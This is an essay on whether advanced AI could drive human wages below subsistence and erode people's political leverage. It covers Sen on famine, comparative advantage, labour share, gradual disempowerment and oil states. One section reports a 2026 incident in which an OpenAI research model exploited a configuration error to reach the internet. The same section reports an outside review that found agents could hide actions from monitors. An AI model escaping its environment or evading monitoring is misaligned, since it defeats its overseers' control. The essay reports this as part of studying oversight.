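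There is still dispute over whether the food supply had held up. In February 1943 Bengal's agriculture minister estimated the latest rice crop at 6.9 million tons, about a quarter less than the 9.3 million the province needed. The announcement itself pushed up the price of rice. For months afterwards, officials in London and Delhi insisted that there was no real shortage and that people were hoarding.

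If so, there should have been large hidden stocks. *The Bengal Famine* reports that a house-to-house search in June 1943 found very little. Ó Gráda says it found only 100,000 tons in stores of more than 400 maunds (about 15 tonnes) each, enough to feed the province for about four days at the minister's rate of consumption. At the end of July the British war cabinet still blamed the shortage on hoarding, and offered at most 50,000 tons of Australian wheat and 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley.

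The search weakens the claim that hoarders were holding back enough rice to feed everyone, but it does not show how large the harvest had been, and the harvest figures are too poor to settle that. *Churchill and the Bengal Famine* (2020) explains that officials estimated the area planted and multiplied it by a standard yield. This method can easily miss a bad year, because a storm or crop disease lowers the yield without changing the area planted. The historian Mark Tauger and Sen even disagreed, in letters to The New York Review of Books, about which official table of the main autumn harvest Sen had used. *The Bengal Famine and the Nationalist Case for Food*, however, reports that later research has largely supported Sen's emphasis on entitlements.

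Sen must be roughly right about the food supply for Bengal to count as a case where people starved while the total food supply held up. If the harvest was a quarter too small, the total fell short too. Wartime Bengal was also very different from the free market in Coles and Hammond's model, because officials were seizing rice and boats and deciding whom to feed first. We therefore can't conclude from the famine that the same people would have died in a perfect market.

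A shortage would not explain who starved. Sen accepts that a fall in the food supply can cause a famine, but points out that it affects each person through what they can buy, grow or claim. A munitions worker in Calcutta had a job and a ration that officials were determined to protect, while a boatman without a boat had no way to earn his food, however large the harvest.

Sen made the same point about rich countries in 1981, arguing that Britain and America avoided famine because of social security, not because their people were rich on average. With so many people out of work, he thought, there would have been widespread starvation without the benefits they were legally entitled to.

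## Do the differences between humans and horses guarantee people paid work?

In Coles and Hammond's farming economy, most of the landless starve because they cannot sell their work for enough to live on. Draft horses lost their place when their work stopped paying for their upkeep. People differ from horses in ways that might protect them. They can choose what to sell and learn new tasks, and customers sometimes want a human to do the work.

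### Trading with machines that are better at everything

A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than someone else would. A person can have one even when a machine is better at every task. Suppose a machine can write 20 reports or cook 10 meals in an hour, while Maria can write one report or cook two meals.

| | Reports per hour | Meals per hour | Reports given up per meal |
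|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Maria | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

If Maria sells her meals for one report each, an hour of cooking earns her two reports, twice as many as she could have written in that time. The machine's owner gets two meals for two reports instead of giving up four. Both gain, so Maria can still find customers.

Whether Maria can live on what customers pay her depends on the price of machine cooking and her own living costs. Suppose the machine rents for $50 an hour and cooks ten meals in that time, and customers bring their own ingredients. A machine-cooked meal then costs $5, so Maria can charge at most $5 a meal, or $80 for the 16 meals she cooks in an eight-hour day. If her food and room cost $40 a day, she can live on that.

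Now suppose manufacturers can copy the machine cheaply, and the rent falls to $5 an hour. Maria can then earn at most $8 a day. Her comparative advantage is the same, since none of the numbers in the table have changed. If her food and room have also become ten times cheaper, she is no worse off. If they still cost $40 because land and energy are scarce, she cannot support herself.

Barnett (2025) makes the same objection in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trade, but a worker's wage can still be too low to buy enough food.

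Cheap copying would also bring machines into work first left to people, as the economist Pascual Restrepo explains in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). If machines wrote all the reports and people did all the cooking, the number of reports would grow as machines multiplied, while the number of meals stayed the same. It would then become profitable to move some machines into cooking. Machines would do both tasks, and their costs would set the price of a meal.

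People may not even get the work they can do more cheaply than AI. In *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps and find that comparative advantage can fail to predict who does each step when AI does several in a row. Suppose an AI does the first and last steps of a job, and the middle step costs $2 if a person does it and $3 if the AI does. If passing the work to the person and back costs $1 each way, using the person costs $4, so it is cheaper to let the AI do the whole job.

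### Can people do what AI cannot?

A more hopeful argument is that people could keep paid work because AI's abilities are uneven. One kind of worker is a perfect substitute for another only if it replaces the same number of them in every task. An AI that could replace 1,000 programmers but only two economists would not be a perfect substitute for people. Hiring another economist would free some AI for programming, where it is far more useful. On this view, horses had nothing to specialise in because engines beat them by about the same margin at everything.

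The history of the tractor casts doubt on that contrast. Early tractors were imperfect substitutes for horses too, but farmers gave up their last horses once tractors could do every task cheaply enough, even if they did some tasks better than others. Working alongside AI can also make a person more productive without raising her pay. For example, if AI makes economic advice plentiful, the price of that advice may fall faster than each economist's output rises.

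People are more adaptable than horses. A farmer can learn to drive a tractor, and many people now work in jobs that did not exist a century ago. Adaptability protects them as long as they can learn new tasks before AI can do them. Barnett defines AGI as technology that can replace people in all work, including tasks nobody has invented yet. If developers build such a system, retraining alone will not keep people ahead of it.

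Albrecht argues that people might keep some jobs even when AI is much cheaper, because a mistake in surgery, aviation or structural engineering can cost more than automation saves. Suppose an AI designs a bridge for $1,000, with a 1% chance of a failure that costs $10 million. The expected cost is $101,000. An engineer who charges $20,000 to check the design and cuts the risk to 0.1% lowers the expected cost to $31,000, including the fee.

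But suppose a better AI cuts the risk without her to 0.1%, and her check only halves that. The expected cost is then $11,000 without her and $26,000 with her. Her job depends on how many errors she can still catch, unless the law requires a human signature.

### When could wages fall below subsistence?

Barnett's model treats AGIs as additional workers. In its fuller version,

output = A × labour^a × capital^b × land^c

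Here A is the level of technology, capital means things such as factories and roads, and the exponents a, b and c add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. The table uses exponents of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, chosen only for illustration, and keeps technology constant.

| What grows a thousandfold | Wage, compared with before | Rent per acre, compared with before |
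|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 0.06 times | 63 times |
| Labour and capital | 0.5 times | 501 times |
| Labour, capital and land | 1 times | 1 times |

Barnett thinks the number of AGIs could grow as fast as manufacturers can make computer hardware, while doubling the American railway network would take far longer. Wages could then fall sharply because each worker would have less equipment. Wages would recover as people and AGIs built more equipment, but not completely, because the supply of land can't grow much.

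Better technology could restore the wage. In the second row, this would take a doubling of A, which would also double the rent, so an hour's pay would still buy only a thousandth as much land as before. The model has only one product, so it does not show how expensive food would become. That would depend on how much land farmers needed to grow it.

Barnett expects technology to keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output from the same resources by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is good evidence that growth must eventually slow, but weak evidence about when. Barnett's guess, which does not come from the model, is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance that they will within a century.

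In Coles and Hammond's economy, deaths among the landless kept the wage from falling further. AGIs would remove that limit by replacing those who died. The wage could then fall as low as the cost of running an AGI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett does not predict that people will starve, since they could have other income. In *Life after work* (2025), he and two co-authors expect most people to become much better off as wages collapse.

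Restrepo is more optimistic about wages. He assumes that AGI can do all work with enough compute (computing resources), and that compute keeps growing. A worker's pay then approaches the value of the compute that would replace her. He shows that total wages cannot fall below their pre-AGI level if compute and human skills are the only scarce resources.

In his proof, he imagines a small but representative group of workers who set up a zone without AGI. There they could produce what they produced before and pay themselves their old wages. In a competitive economy, no rearrangement of workers can raise total output. Moving the group into the zone therefore cannot add more output than the rest of the economy loses, so the group must already earn at least its old wages outside.

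The proof fails if the workers need land or other scarce resources, because the zone would have to outbid the AGI economy for those resources. Restrepo doubts that this would lower wages much, since AGI could also help people produce more energy and use land better. He adds that the combined income from work, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That would help people who own land, but not people like Coles and Hammond's landless. The result also concerns total wages, so some workers could lose while others gain.

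### Why wages could rise before they fall

Economists often model automation by dividing production into tasks. Suppose there are 100 workers and 900 machines, and each can do one unit of work. A unit of output takes one unit of work, spread evenly over many tasks, all of them necessary. Workers can do every task, but machines can do only some.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Pay per worker | Labour's share of income |
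|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 200 | 2 | 100% |
| Just under 90% | Almost 1,000 | Almost 10 | 100% |
| Over 90% | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

Until machines can do 90% of the tasks, the shortage of workers limits production and some machines stand idle. Employers compete for workers, who receive all the income. Past 90%, there are more workers than the remaining human tasks need. Some workers then have to compete with machines, and everyone's pay falls to what a machine earns.

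In practice, wages would probably change less abruptly, because firms can often use more of one kind of work to make up for less of another. But the example shows how wages can rise through most of a period of automation and then collapse near its end, much as the demand for horses did.

Restrepo finds that the speed of the change depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise steadily. If compute is plentiful but the necessary algorithms are missing, each new algorithm can replace people as soon as it works, so wages can drop suddenly. In this second case, people with a particular skill always lose pay when AGI takes over the last task that needed it.

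He also describes work that the economy can grow without, such as crafts or hospitality. People might keep some of it permanently, but the cost of automating it would cap their wages. Some of these jobs may survive because they pay too little to be worth automating.

### Wages and the labour share

Labour's share of income can fall while wages rise, if total income grows fast enough. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows that, when the amount of ordinary capital is fixed, this depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can swap AI for people. If the elasticity is above 1, more AI lowers labour's share. More AI still raises wages if the elasticity is below 1 divided by capital's share of income. For example, if capital's share is one-third, that limit is 3, so at an elasticity of 2, more AI raises wages and lowers labour's share.

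*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) finds that this may describe the United States today, where the labour share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. The paper estimates that more automation would lower that share further but raise average wages, though some workers' wages could fall and inequality could grow. In another model, from *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), people have fewer tasks left as the economy nears full automation, but growth in ordinary capital, or AI that makes people more productive at those tasks, can make up for the loss.

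The outlook in these models is better for wages than for the labour share. In Restrepo's model the share falls towards zero even though total wages do not fall. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computers could perform about 10^21, the equivalent of only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But he also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second, about 10^26 times as much as eight billion brains, even at 10^18 operations per second for each brain. If pay depended on computing power, almost all income would go to the owners of computers.

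### Demand for work done by people

A farmer who wanted a ploughed field did not mind whether a horse or a tractor ploughed it, but someone who goes to a concert may want to hear a human musician. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas calls work where customers care about who does it the relational sector, and includes much of teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. Starbucks, for example, automated more of its work, then reversed course and hired more baristas because customers liked the hospitality.

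Albrecht asks where people spend the money that automation saves them. Demand for human work would vanish only if no purchase involved a person at any stage, from design to delivery. In 1929 Americans spent most of their money on goods, but as factories made goods cheaper, spending shifted towards services, which now make up about two-thirds of consumer spending. Workers receive a larger share of the value of services than of goods.

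He also points out that labour receives 67% of the value added in the industries that use software most heavily, compared with 55% in those that use it least, so heavy software use is compatible with a lot of human work. But industries that employ many office workers also need a lot of software, so the figures do not show that software raised the labour share.

Imas expects people to spend more on human services as they get richer. He cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes account for over 75% of the historical shift in spending between sectors. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap is much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education.

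Imas also tested how people value human work in experiments that used real bids on art prints. Telling people a print was the only copy, rather than one of many, raised the value of human-made art by 44% but of AI-generated art by only 21%. People seem to think of AI art as easy to copy, however few copies exist. The results suggest a human maker can add value, but a preference about art prints may not carry over to nursing or accountancy.

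A mild preference for human work could have a large effect. Philip Trammell illustrates this in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) with a formula for how satisfied a consumer is:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Suppose machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human services at most 1. The quantity of human services stays at 1 while the quantity of machine-made goods grows, and prices reflect the satisfaction from one more unit of each. With 1 unit of machine-made goods, people spend about 9% of their money on human services. With 5 units of machine-made goods they spend 52%, and with 10 almost 99%, because they have so many machine-made goods by then that another one is worth almost nothing to them.

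Trammell thinks this is unlikely, because machines will make new kinds of goods rather than just more of the same ones. Coca-Cola's original drink had over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 and has under 20% today. Companies kept inventing new drinks instead of making more of one rival until customers tired of it. A Mongolian economist in the year 1000 might likewise have predicted that people with enough horses and yurts would spend the rest of their money on singers, but later generations bought cars and phones. Machines that can invent new products could keep drawing money away from human services.

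People's time is also limited, so they might skip even a free concert once AI entertainment was good enough. Human services would also compete for people's money with other scarce things, such as natural beaches, and with spending that people never tire of, such as trying to live longer. Rivals in a war or lawsuit may never have enough machine-made goods, because each side is trying to outdo the other. The very rich can compete for status by owning more companies instead of hiring more people.

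Trammell and Imas both cite Joachim Hubmer's research on the United States, which finds that, at any given time, richer households spend a larger share of their money on products that take more human work. Yet as the country has grown richer, labour's share of income has fallen, because businesses have found new uses for capital. What the rich buy today is therefore a poor guide to what everyone will buy once they are equally rich and have more products to choose from.

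Imas replies that singers are too narrow an example. The relational sectors employ nearly 50 million Americans, and he expects the human part of a doctor's or teacher's job to matter more when AI handles the rest. But many customers now hire people for these jobs because no machine can do them well, so the 50 million figure does not show how many customers would still pay for a person if a machine did the work equally well.

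In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas agrees that the data to answer this don't exist. Researchers would have to ask people how much more they would pay to have a human do a particular part of a service. He also says the relational argument works only if replacing a person, unlike replacing a horse, makes the product less valuable.

### What a 4.5% labour share would mean

Albrecht offers a calculation to show that human work would survive even very extensive automation. Suppose AI takes over 85% of the economy completely, and people spend the remaining 15% on things that are at least 30% human labour. The labour share would then be at least

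0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5%

He calls this the lowest possible bound, but both numbers in it are assumptions. The 30% looks cautious compared with today's industries, and it is also cautious to count no human work in the other 85%. But Trammell argues that the 15% could keep shrinking. If people spent 5% on products that were 10% human labour, labour's share would be 0.5%. Trammell also says that a stable share below 5% would have much the same consequences as one that fell to zero, such as extreme inequality and a few people having most of the influence over the future.

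The labour share is now about 60%. If it fell to 4.5%, total output would have to grow about 13-fold (60 ÷ 4.5) for workers to earn as much in total as they do today. That would require growth of about 5% a year if the fall took 50 years, or about 14% a year if it took 20. If the labour share fell to 0.5%, output would have to grow 120-fold.

Even then, a steady income might not be enough to live on. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and spends $20,000 of it on food, rent and energy. If her pay keeps up with average prices but those essentials triple in price relative to the average, she would need $60,000 for them alone. This could happen if cheaper software and entertainment kept the average down.

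Total labour income is also a poor guide to how many people earn it. A few famous performers could receive most of it. If a few owners had most of the money, billions of people might compete to cook, sing and care for them. The workers' wages could then fall for the same reason as the wages of Coles and Hammond's landless.

### Jobs so far

Current employment figures do not show a general collapse in the demand for workers. Imas told Patel that the share of Americans of prime working age with a job was at its highest level apart from the peak in 2000. Young people in some occupations may be doing worse. In an August 2026 update to their study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But AI may not be the main cause of such gaps. Brookings' *Research on AI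 and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a study by Iscenko and Millet, who also found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations. The fall began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and fits the rise in interest rates better. All this evidence comes from a time when AI still leaves many tasks to people, so it cannot show what would happen if AI could do nearly all of them.

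### Will machines always need people?

In a 2023 post on his blog, Economics from the Top Down, Blair Fix gives two reasons why the differences between humans and horses might guarantee people paid work. His economic reason is that businesses need customers. If every business replaced its workers with machines, nobody would have wages to spend, sales would collapse, and companies would stop buying machines.

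But a company that cuts its own wage bill keeps all of the saving, while the lost sales fall mostly on other companies, so each can gain by automating even if they all lose when everyone does it. Companies can also sell to the people who own the machines, or to other companies that are building more of them, instead of to workers. Imas has argued that sales could still shrink if the owners already had everything they wanted, but shrinking sales would not by themselves lead companies to hire people again.

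Fix's other reason is that machines cannot maintain themselves. ChatGPT would stop working within seconds if people stopped supplying electricity to the computers that run it. Living things find their own energy and repair their own bodies, and he thinks machines might need roughly a billion years of evolution to do the same.

Machines depend on people today. Trammell told Patel that no product is yet fully automated when you count the work that went into the machines and materials used to make it. For American computers and electronics, only about half of the value added along the whole supply chain goes to capital.

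But engineers do not have to copy evolution. They need robots that can do the work of electricians, miners and factory technicians, and one robot can repair another. Fix gave driving as an example of an everyday skill that machines struggled to learn. In March 2026, Trammell wrote in his Forethought essay that many passengers preferred Waymo's driverless taxis to an Uber with a human driver. Driving on mapped streets is easier than repairing a damaged power station, so these taxis do not show that robots will soon handle maintenance. Restrepo's model assumes that robots can do physical work given enough energy and compute.

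Even if machines always needed some human maintenance, that work might not require billions of people. The technicians might be able to demand high wages, but people with other skills could still be without work.

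## Could ownership, politics and markets keep the economy serving people?

People who cannot sell their work might still live on their property or on public support. Draft horses owned no pasture and had no say in the laws that let farmers replace them with tractors and turn the land over to cattle. People own the farms, the power stations and the AI companies, and they make the laws that owners must follow. How far this protects them depends on whether their ownership and political power would last in an economy that no longer needed human work.

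### Income without work

Owners receive capital income, such as rent from land or dividends from shares. Suppose a nurse needs $40,000 a year and owns shares that pay 5%. She could live without working if she had $800,000 in shares, but $100,000 would bring in only $5,000 a year. If an AI boom made her $100,000 in shares eight times as valuable, she could live on the dividends, as long as the shares still paid 5% and her living costs stayed the same, but a neighbour who owned no shares would gain nothing.

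The nurse would also miss the boom if she lost her job before it began and sold her shares to pay the rent. Or she might own the wrong assets. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

Some AI companies are now letting the public buy shares. Anthropic, for example, was due to offer its shares on the stock market on 19 November 2026, according to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But selling shares spreads ownership only among people with savings to invest.

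A government could instead tax the owners and share out the money, as with the tax on land rent in Coles and Hammond's farming economy. Suppose output is $100,000 per person and all of it goes to owners of capital. A 20% tax, shared equally, would give everyone $20,000 a year. If output grew fivefold, a 4% tax would raise the same amount. Growth therefore makes the payment easier to afford, but the owners may still be able to block or avoid the tax.

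American states have often given up tax revenue to attract data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres costs nearly $3.3 billion. A state that fears losing investment to its neighbours may find it hard to tax AI heavily, even if most of its voters want it to.

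Public payments also need continued political support. A new government can cut a benefit in its first budget, but would usually find it harder to confiscate shares. Giving everyone shares might therefore protect them better than a yearly payment, although poor people might soon have to sell theirs. Either way, people rely on courts, tax offices and elected governments to enforce their claims. Kulveit and colleagues question whether these institutions would keep enforcing them if they no longer needed people.

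### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, though far from perfectly. They see two reasons. People control these systems explicitly by voting, choosing what to buy, going on strike or boycotting companies. The systems also need human work and thought to function, which creates an incentive to look after people even when nobody is deliberately steering the systems.

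Coffee reaches a city because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work for pay. Customers can afford it mainly because they have jobs too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers receive most of the income. On this account, the economy mostly serves people because people do most of the producing and buying.

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly's argument that this need pushed states to be more responsive to their citizens. A government that wants a productive workforce has a reason to build schools. One that wants to suppress a protest needs the police to obey, and they may refuse if their families are in the crowd. Harmful ideologies also depended on living followers, so those that ruined their own communities tended to disappear with them.

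If AI took over this work, the second kind of protection would weaken. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would lose less revenue if its citizens were sick or badly educated, and automated police would not refuse orders. Explicit control would weaken as well. Strikers have little bargaining power against a company that can run without them, and a boycott achieves little if the boycotters account for only a small part of the company's sales. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI to draft laws that few people could understand.

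Being needed protected Calcutta's war workers during the Bengal famine, but it does not always protect people. Plantation owners depended on the labour of enslaved people and used force to stop them from withholding it. Work gives people leverage only if they can refuse to do it and nobody else can easily take their place.

### Why people might not stop the change

People would presumably notice that they were losing influence, but Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons they might still fail to prevent it. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision could lose business to faster rivals, and a country that did the same could fall behind militarily. Each might prefer that everyone slowed down, but would lose by slowing down alone.

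Governments often restrain companies, and public opinion restrains governments, but companies can also influence both. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking. If AI companies became much richer, they could use the same methods on a larger scale.

If most people lost their wages and the state supported them with taxes on AI, they would have an income but depend more on the government. It could threaten to stop their payments, and because it would depend less on them for revenue, they could no longer put pressure on it by withholding taxes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue themselves, but they worry that redistribution would make people's safety depend more on the state just as the state has less reason to serve them.

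### Losing influence and losing a livelihood

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but they control a shrinking share of the economy and make fewer of its important decisions. Output could grow quickly while more and more of it went to purposes no person had chosen. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy overall.

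A relative loss could lead to an absolute one if AI companies, or AIs that controlled their own money, outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Food and heating could become unaffordable while entertainment stayed cheap. Businesses might also stop maintaining the farms, roads and factories that people rely on, because other uses paid better. But a relative loss does not always lead to an absolute one. England's aristocrats lost much of their power without going hungry, though they lived in a country whose courts kept protecting their property.

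Many past governments have treated people terribly, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could make things worse. Those governments still relied on people, and systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. This was a form of self-correction, although it could come too late for millions of people. If machines grew the food, ran the offices and served in the army, a famine among humans would no longer threaten the system with collapse.

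Kulveit and colleagues admit that the protection people get from being needed is hard to see, because nobody has ever lived without it. It is therefore hard to measure how much protection people would have left if they were no longer needed.

### Evidence from oil states

The closest existing cases are countries that live largely on oil, which political scientists call rentier states. A government that earns most of its money by selling oil abroad has less need of its citizens' work and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues draw on research from the 1980s that described how people who pay little tax take less part in politics, and how a government with oil money can buy the support of the army and other powerful groups.

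Gulf monarchies such as Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates fit this description. They do not tax wages, and they give citizens generous public services and many government jobs. Ruling families hold most of the political power. Citizens live comfortably but have limited control over their governments, so they are much closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment.

Migrants do most of the work in these countries but have even less political influence than citizens. The economy depends on migrant labour, but employers can usually replace one migrant with another. Getting a share of the oil money has therefore depended more on citizenship than on work. This is evidence against the idea that a state looks after people mainly because it needs their labour, and suggests that legal status can matter more.

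Norway is the best-known case of an oil producer that stayed democratic. It was already a democracy when companies found oil in its waters in the late 1960s, and its elected governments have put much of the oil money into a public investment fund. Oil made Equatorial Guinea one of Africa's richest countries per person in the 1990s and 2000s, but much of the population remained poor, and the president who had seized power in 1979 stayed in office.

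Both countries kept the kind of government they had before the oil arrived. Oil money may therefore do more to strengthen existing institutions than to replace them, although two countries are far too few to establish this. Bad government can also cause dependence on oil, because a badly governed country may fail to develop other industries.

If AI wealth had a similar effect, people in countries with strong courts and elections would have better prospects than people elsewhere. But oil states are a milder case than the one Kulveit and colleagues fear. Norway still taxes wages, and even the richest oil monarchy needs human soldiers and officials. A government with advanced AI might not need wage taxes, human soldiers or human officials.

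### Resistance as feedback

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that stories of gradual disempowerment are too smooth because they include feedback that makes the risk worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse it. People in these stories mostly watch as they lose control of institutions. He thinks real people would argue about what was happening, organise, vote, strike and perhaps revolt.

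He starts from the idea that people act on their beliefs about a technology, right or wrong, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by panicking. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may campaign against it even if higher interest rates caused most of the job losses. Evidence that AI has had little effect on employment so far might not prevent a political reaction.

Jedlička expects opposing groups to form. Employees and suppliers of AI companies, and people attached to AI companions, might defend the technology, while people who had lost jobs or independence might fight it. He also doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly around the world, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls companies more tightly.

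Jedlička's historical examples show that resistance is common, but not that it succeeds. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He acknowledges that the direct effects were often short-lived. In 2023 American film and television writers went on strike, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. They were in a better position than most people would be after full automation, because the studios still needed their scripts.

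Jedlička also overstates how much Kulveit and colleagues leave out. They propose compulsory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and stronger democratic institutions, all of which would push against the trend. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary, because companies and countries would gain by evading them. They also discuss revolt, but think that AI surveillance and automated forces could suppress it. They and Jedlička therefore disagree mainly about how strong the opposing feedback would be and whether it would come early enough.

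Jedlička makes a good argument about timing. He uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which the expectation of very advanced AI changes society so much that it redirects the technology itself. People could then react before such AI arrives. If they act while employers, armies and tax offices still need them, they have far more leverage than they would afterwards, so predicting disempowerment could help to prevent it.

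He does not claim this will happen. A failed uprising could strengthen the people in power for decades, and a successful one could turn out badly. He also warns against survivorship bias, which is drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived. Societies have often corrected dangerous uses of technology, but that does not show they would do so when facing AI more intelligent than people.

### The corrections of 2026

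An early test of how people respond came in September 2026, when one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It also blocked internet access before resuming training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no escape route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

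In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

The pause shows that a leading company will stop training to fix a specific fault. It is much weaker evidence that companies would stop because AI was taking over too much of the economy, since no software patch would solve that problem. The pause lasted only 11 days, and by 19 November Mowshowitz was already writing about new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

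Employees of AI companies had asked for something more ambitious in July. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. It does not ask for an immediate slowdown. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the day of its launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The total later reached 1,171. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among those who signed.

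The letter describes the same competitive trap that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Its signatories have unusual leverage because the companies cannot easily replace them. But according to the letter, leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. If the companies succeed, they will need these employees much less, so the signatories have the most influence before the development they are worried about.

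Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that in November Pachocki proposed perplexity as a measure that might help companies coordinate a slowdown. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as uncertain about the next word as if it had to choose between ten equally likely ones. A shared measure of progress could help rivals check whether everyone was keeping to an agreed pace, but they would still have to agree on that pace and enforce it.

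Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI agreed to let in at least some outside evaluators, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out what he thinks AI laws should contain. Mowshowitz also reports that many people have spoken out against handing the future over to AI, but he expects very strong pressure to hand it over.

The strongest public reaction came from voters. In the US elections on 3 November, voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The measures ranged from outright bans to advisory votes. By the article's count, voters sided against the industry in all but one, although other counts differed and some results were not yet final. In an exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor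 in their choice for Congress.

Many of these voters worried about their electricity bills. AI companies and households were competing for the same electricity, which is a small version of the contest for resources that could lead to absolute disempowerment. Voters could respond, whether or not the companies needed them as workers, because the law gives towns a say over what companies build there.

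They also won against much richer opponents. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites a campaign group's estimate that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that pro-AI political groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. But money may have more influence over taxes. In the same month as Kahn's article, Fortune reported that billionaires had spent $378 million to defeat Proposition 40, a proposed billionaire tax in California.

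The local votes may not slow AI much overall. The Free Press Journal reports that companies might build in other states instead, and that the effect on projects already under way is unclear. A town can protect its own land and water, but only a national or international rule could limit the total amount built.

These events support Jedlička's claim that people will not simply stand by. They are weaker evidence of what would happen later, because everyone who brought about a correction still had some leverage. Managers could stop the training, researchers had skills their employers needed, and voters had legal powers that governments still respected. AI agents helped find the security flaws, but people decided to look for them and to act on the results.

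### Can competition hold back machines that copy themselves?

Even if governments did little, businesses might reject AI systems that wasted resources on themselves, since a machine that makes nothing for customers would seem a bad investment. But the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that evolution tends to favour selfish species, and that future AIs would probably be among them. AI systems better at spreading would become more common, whether or not they were good for people.

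Hendrycks was concerned that AIs could outcompete humans. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) tests a related idea with an economic model in which machines work for people and do not compete with them directly. People own all the firms and all the electricity, and they can unplug any machine.

Machines use a fixed supply of electricity to make either new machines or consumer goods. Each machine's software sets how many new machines it builds before it makes consumer goods, and the machine copies that software into every machine it builds. Machines wear out after one round of production, so each must build one new machine on average to keep their number steady.

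Suppose, for illustration, that the same electricity supply can run 100 machines that produce 200 units of output in total, or 300 machines that produce 300. Each machine produces less in the second case because it gets less power.

| | Best outcome for people | Machines make only machines |
|---|---|---|
| Number of machines | 100 | 300 |
| Total output | 200 | 300 |
| Output used to replace machines | 100 | 300 |
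| Goods for people | 100 | 0 |

Total output is 50% larger in the second case, although people get nothing. The problem shows up in net output, which subtracts the cost of replacing worn-out machines and falls from 100 to zero.

Both cases can be a Walrasian equilibrium, where supply equals demand in every market, so Ely and Szentes ask which of them is evolutionarily stable. Suppose a copying error produces a few machines that make slightly more than one copy each. The equilibrium is unstable if these machines can multiply while they are rare, and the same test applies to competing species.

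The market can pass this test if buyers can read each machine's software perfectly and pay nothing for a machine that makes too many copies. The firm that runs such a machine then earns too little to pay for full power, so it gives the machine less power or none, and the error does not spread. This fails if buyers pay the same for every machine, because the faster copiers then multiply even though everyone can identify them.

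If buyers cannot distinguish between machines, every machine gets the same price and the same electricity. A machine that makes 1.01 copies of itself then leaves slightly more descendants than a machine that makes exactly one. Its descendants gradually take over, and machines that make still more copies can replace them in turn, so the only stable result is that people get nothing.

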